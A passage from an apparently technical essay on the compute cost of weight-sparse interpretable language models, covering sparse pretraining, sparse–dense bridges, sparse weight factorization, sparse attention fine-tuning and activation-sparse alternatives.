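A sparse training method can look better or worse depending on which dense network it is compared with. For example, RigL's ResNet-50 at a density of 0.1 did worse than a dense network of the same shape but better than a small dense network with about as many weights as the sparse one.

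The estimate of 100 to 1,000 and the finding that sparse models have 16-fold smaller circuits both belong in the last row. I calculated the size of the dense model in that row from the estimate. If the calculation is right, each nonzero weight in the sparse model replaces 1 to 10 weights in the dense one, and multiplying by zeros would then explain all of the extra inference compute. But at a density of 0.01, zeros account for only a 100-fold overhead, so a larger total would mean that each nonzero weight replaces less than one dense weight.

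### How far sparse models have scaled

Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, but they don't claim that this is a fixed limit.

Training on more tokens and allowing more nonzero weights both lower a sparse language model's loss, but they generally enlarge its circuits, which makes them harder to interpret. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed avoids this tradeoff. However, doubling the width quadruples the size of every square matrix, so compute and memory almost quadruple under masked-dense training, even though the model gains no connections.

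As a second measure of interpretability, the team tested whether a feature's exact strength matters by replacing each activation in a circuit with one of two values. Widening the model generally reduced the damage from this replacement as well, though the results were very noisy. Allowing more nonzero weights also helped, even though it enlarges circuits, so the sparsest model isn't the most interpretable by every standard.

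Much wider models might also keep concepts from spreading over several nodes. Gao and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders often have millions of features, while their own models have thousands of channels. A square matrix a million channels wide has a trillion entries, and storing them with their gradients and Adam moments takes 16 TB. With four connections per neuron, only 4 million of those entries would be nonzero.

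Interpreting the finished model also takes work. The team ran 256 circuit searches for each combination of model and task, or 5,120 for one model on all 20 tasks. They then spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They expect circuits for complex behaviors in more capable models to be extremely large and think understanding them may require automation.

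### Whether the cost can fall

Gao and colleagues call it "impossible" for weight-sparse models to catch up with dense ones in kernel efficiency, yet describe the systems problems as "tractable". These statements are compatible because the impossibility claim, which is based on the wiring argument, is about parity with dense models, while "tractable" refers to the overhead of the current method, including dense weight gradients, Adam moments and long annealing. Reducing that overhead tenfold would be very useful but would still leave sparse models far behind dense ones.

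The estimate also comes from an implementation that the team didn't optimize for speed. Early in the project, they tried changes that would have allowed sparse kernels, but many of these required restructuring the code in ways that slowed down experiments, so they prioritized fast experiments instead. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about what a serious engineering effort could achieve, although the team thinks that drastic scaling is unlikely without more systems research.

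The team suggests a weight-sparse mixture of experts as future work. The chip could skip every expert that a token doesn't use and still multiply the others as dense matrices. If one expert in 32 were active, the feed-forward blocks would need 1/32 of the multiplications at the same total size. The team hopes this would also help interpretability by letting a model have more weights without using all of them on every token.

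Gao and colleagues aim to train a series of interpretable models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but don't expect to train interpretable frontier models. They hope the same circuit patterns recur in larger dense models. In the post announcing the work, they write that fully interpreting a model as capable as GPT-3 could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition.

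A rough calculation suggests that a large lab could supply the compute to train an extremely sparse model. Suppose a dense model with 7 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, is as capable as GPT-3. Training it takes about six operations per weight per token, or $8.4\times10^{22}$ in total. At 100 to 1,000 times that amount, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 25 to 250 days.

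But at a density of 1/1000, the sparse model would have 0.7 to 7 billion nonzero weights, roughly ten to several hundred times as many as Gao and colleagues could manage while preserving interpretability. The calculation also assumes that the compute ratio measured on small models trained on Python code holds for a much larger general model, and nobody knows whether it does. I therefore think losing interpretability at scale is a more serious obstacle to the GPT-3 goal than the compute.

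### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

To get around the inefficiency, Gao and colleagues suggest either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models. They tried extraction by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model and connecting the two with bridges.

Before every attention and feed-forward block, an encoder $f_i$ translates the dense model's activations $h_i^{\text{d}}$ into the sparse model's activations $h_i^{\text{s}}$, and a decoder $g_i$ translates in the other direction. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder also zeroes all but its largest outputs. Training adds a penalty for translation errors to the usual loss:

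$$\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}),\,h_i^{\text{s}}\big)+\text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}),\,h_i^{\text{d}}\big),$$

where NMSE is a normalized mean squared error. Two further penalties apply to hybrid models. The program runs the dense model up to some block, translates the activations and finishes with the sparse model, or does the reverse. It then penalizes any difference between the hybrid's predictions and those of the dense model. A four-layer model has eight blocks and therefore 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense blocks, but the penalties cover only mixtures that switch once.

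The team tested bridges on four-layer models. In one sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotes. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, calculated how the sparse channel would change if the quotes were single, and used the bridge to translate that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

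These edits show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to a usable direction in the dense one, but they don't show that the dense model computes that direction in the same way. Anyone trying to explain the dense model needs to know whether it does. There is some indirect evidence that the two kinds of model share mechanisms. The very long lists that cause errors in the sparse model's bracket counter also cause errors in dense models of similar capability. Sparse and dense models also predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models that started from different random weights.

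Bridges don't avoid the compute needed for sparse pretraining, because they still require training a complete sparse model. The hybrids add more compute. Trying every switching point at every step would take about 4.5 extra forward passes through each model for a four-layer pair, and more for deeper pairs. Bridges save compute after training, because users can run the dense model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important range of behavior, such as deception or refusal. That should take less compute, but researchers would give up on understanding the rest of the model.

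### Factorizing the weights of a trained model

It may be possible to skip sparse pretraining. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) starts from a dense model and approximates each weight matrix by a product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$. Row $i$ of $B$ and column $i$ of $A$ together define a unit, which reads a few input channels and writes to a few output channels. Researchers can search for circuits by deleting these units, as they would delete neurons.

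The factors minimize the average error on activations $x$ from a small sample of text:

$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx-ABx\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert A\rVert_0+\lVert B\rVert_0\le K.$$

The algorithm adjusts one factor while holding the other fixed, then swaps their roles. Each adjustment alternates between a least-squares step and a step that zeroes all but the largest entries, much like top-k masking.

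In their largest whole-model test, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest GPT-2. The errors built up from layer to layer, so they fine-tuned the nonzero values without changing their positions. For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights in these matrices, about 27 million.

| Method | Training tokens | Loss |
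|---|---|---|
| Factorization only | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Factorization and fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse pretraining | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

Factorization matched sparse pretraining with less than 1% of the tokens, not counting those used to train GPT-2. Excluding them is reasonable for anyone who wants to study an existing model.

The factorized model's circuits were also competitive with the sparse-pretrained model's. On two of four tasks, both models needed about the same number of connections to reproduce the behavior. On the other two, deleting the circuit affected the factorized model's performance but barely affected the sparse-pretrained model's. This may be partly because the sparse-pretrained model was trained on so little text, since a model that never learned a task has no circuit for it.

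However, this experiment used a density of about 0.32, more than 300 times that of the sparsest models trained from scratch. In a related test on GPT-2's feed-forward output matrices, the method used about 770 units per matrix. At a density of 0.32, each unit would have nearly 1,000 connections on average. That is too many to trace by hand, so researchers would still depend on automated circuit searches.

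The factors also only approximate the original matrix. For one GPT-2 matrix at a density of 0.25, the error was about 40% as large as the matrix, though it mostly affected directions that matter little for the model's predictions. Results on larger models are even more limited. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters.

### Making attention sparse after training

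A different approach leaves the weights dense and restricts which tokens can exchange information. In a transformer, each attention head compares a token's query vector with key vectors from that token and earlier ones, then combines information from all of them in varying proportions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a random gate to every such pair of tokens. The gate between tokens $i$ and $j$ opens with probability $\sigma(q_i^{\mathsf T}k_j)$, where $q_i$ is the query and $k_j$ the key. Fine-tuning minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a chosen limit.

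This reverses the constrained L0 penalty of Gallego-Posada and colleagues, which fixes the density and minimizes the loss. Fixing the loss and minimizing the density suits a model that already performs well, because the researcher can decide in advance how much performance to give up. The table shows the results for two models.

| Model | Tokens per sequence | Attention connections kept | Loss before | Loss after | Time on one H100 |
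|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 64 | 0.22% | 3.48 | about 3.50 | 7 days |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 512 | 0.44% | 2.25 | about 2.29 | 14 days |

In a 64-token sequence, a typical head in the GPT-2 model uses about five of the 2,080 pairs in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier one. Draye and colleagues needed 5 to 97 times fewer attention connections than in the original models to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a letter-copying task, the circuit shrank from 61 attention heads to 9.

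The 0.4% figure isn't comparable to a weight density of 0.004, because each remaining connection still carries information through dense query, key and value matrices, and the feed-forward blocks are as entangled as before. The zeros don't speed up attention either, since the program has to compare every pair of tokens to decide which gates to open.

Fine-tuning also changes how the model works. On two standard tasks, the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 overlapped by only 40% to 50% with those in the original. For individual connections, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% between randomly matched heads. The circuits therefore explain the sparse model better than the original. This would matter less if developers deployed the sparse model, which is plausible because it performs almost as well.

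### Making only part of the model sparse

Another compromise is to leave the hardest parts of a model dense. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that Drori's story models combine a sparse core with a dense output head (the unembedding matrix). They say this balances performance and sparsity better than making the whole model sparse.

At extreme sparsity, a dense head would contain most of the model's connections. With 2,048 channels and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the head has 4.2 million weights, about ten times as many as the rest of the model if that has 400,000 nonzero weights. This may be acceptable because the head only adds up each channel's evidence for each token, and the dense table of token pairs in the OpenAI models is easy to understand even though it has as many entries. But a dense head lets the model spread its evidence for a token across every channel, which removes much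 of the pressure to keep each concept in one place.

Researchers can also limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of nonzero weights, which takes far less extra compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models with different feed-forward widths and different limits on active neurons. Their fitted trend implies that lowering the limit from 64 neurons to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. Their main model needed a feed-forward block eight times as wide as that of an ordinary model with the same loss. Including the attention weights, I estimate that their model uses 5.7 times as much compute per token as the ordinary one, or about 3 times as much if the program skips the outgoing weights of inactive neurons.

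This is much less than the 100-fold minimum for weight-sparse models, although the models are tiny and handle only children's stories. It also loses the main benefit of sparse weights: every neuron keeps all its connections, so the weights don't show which neurons depend on which.
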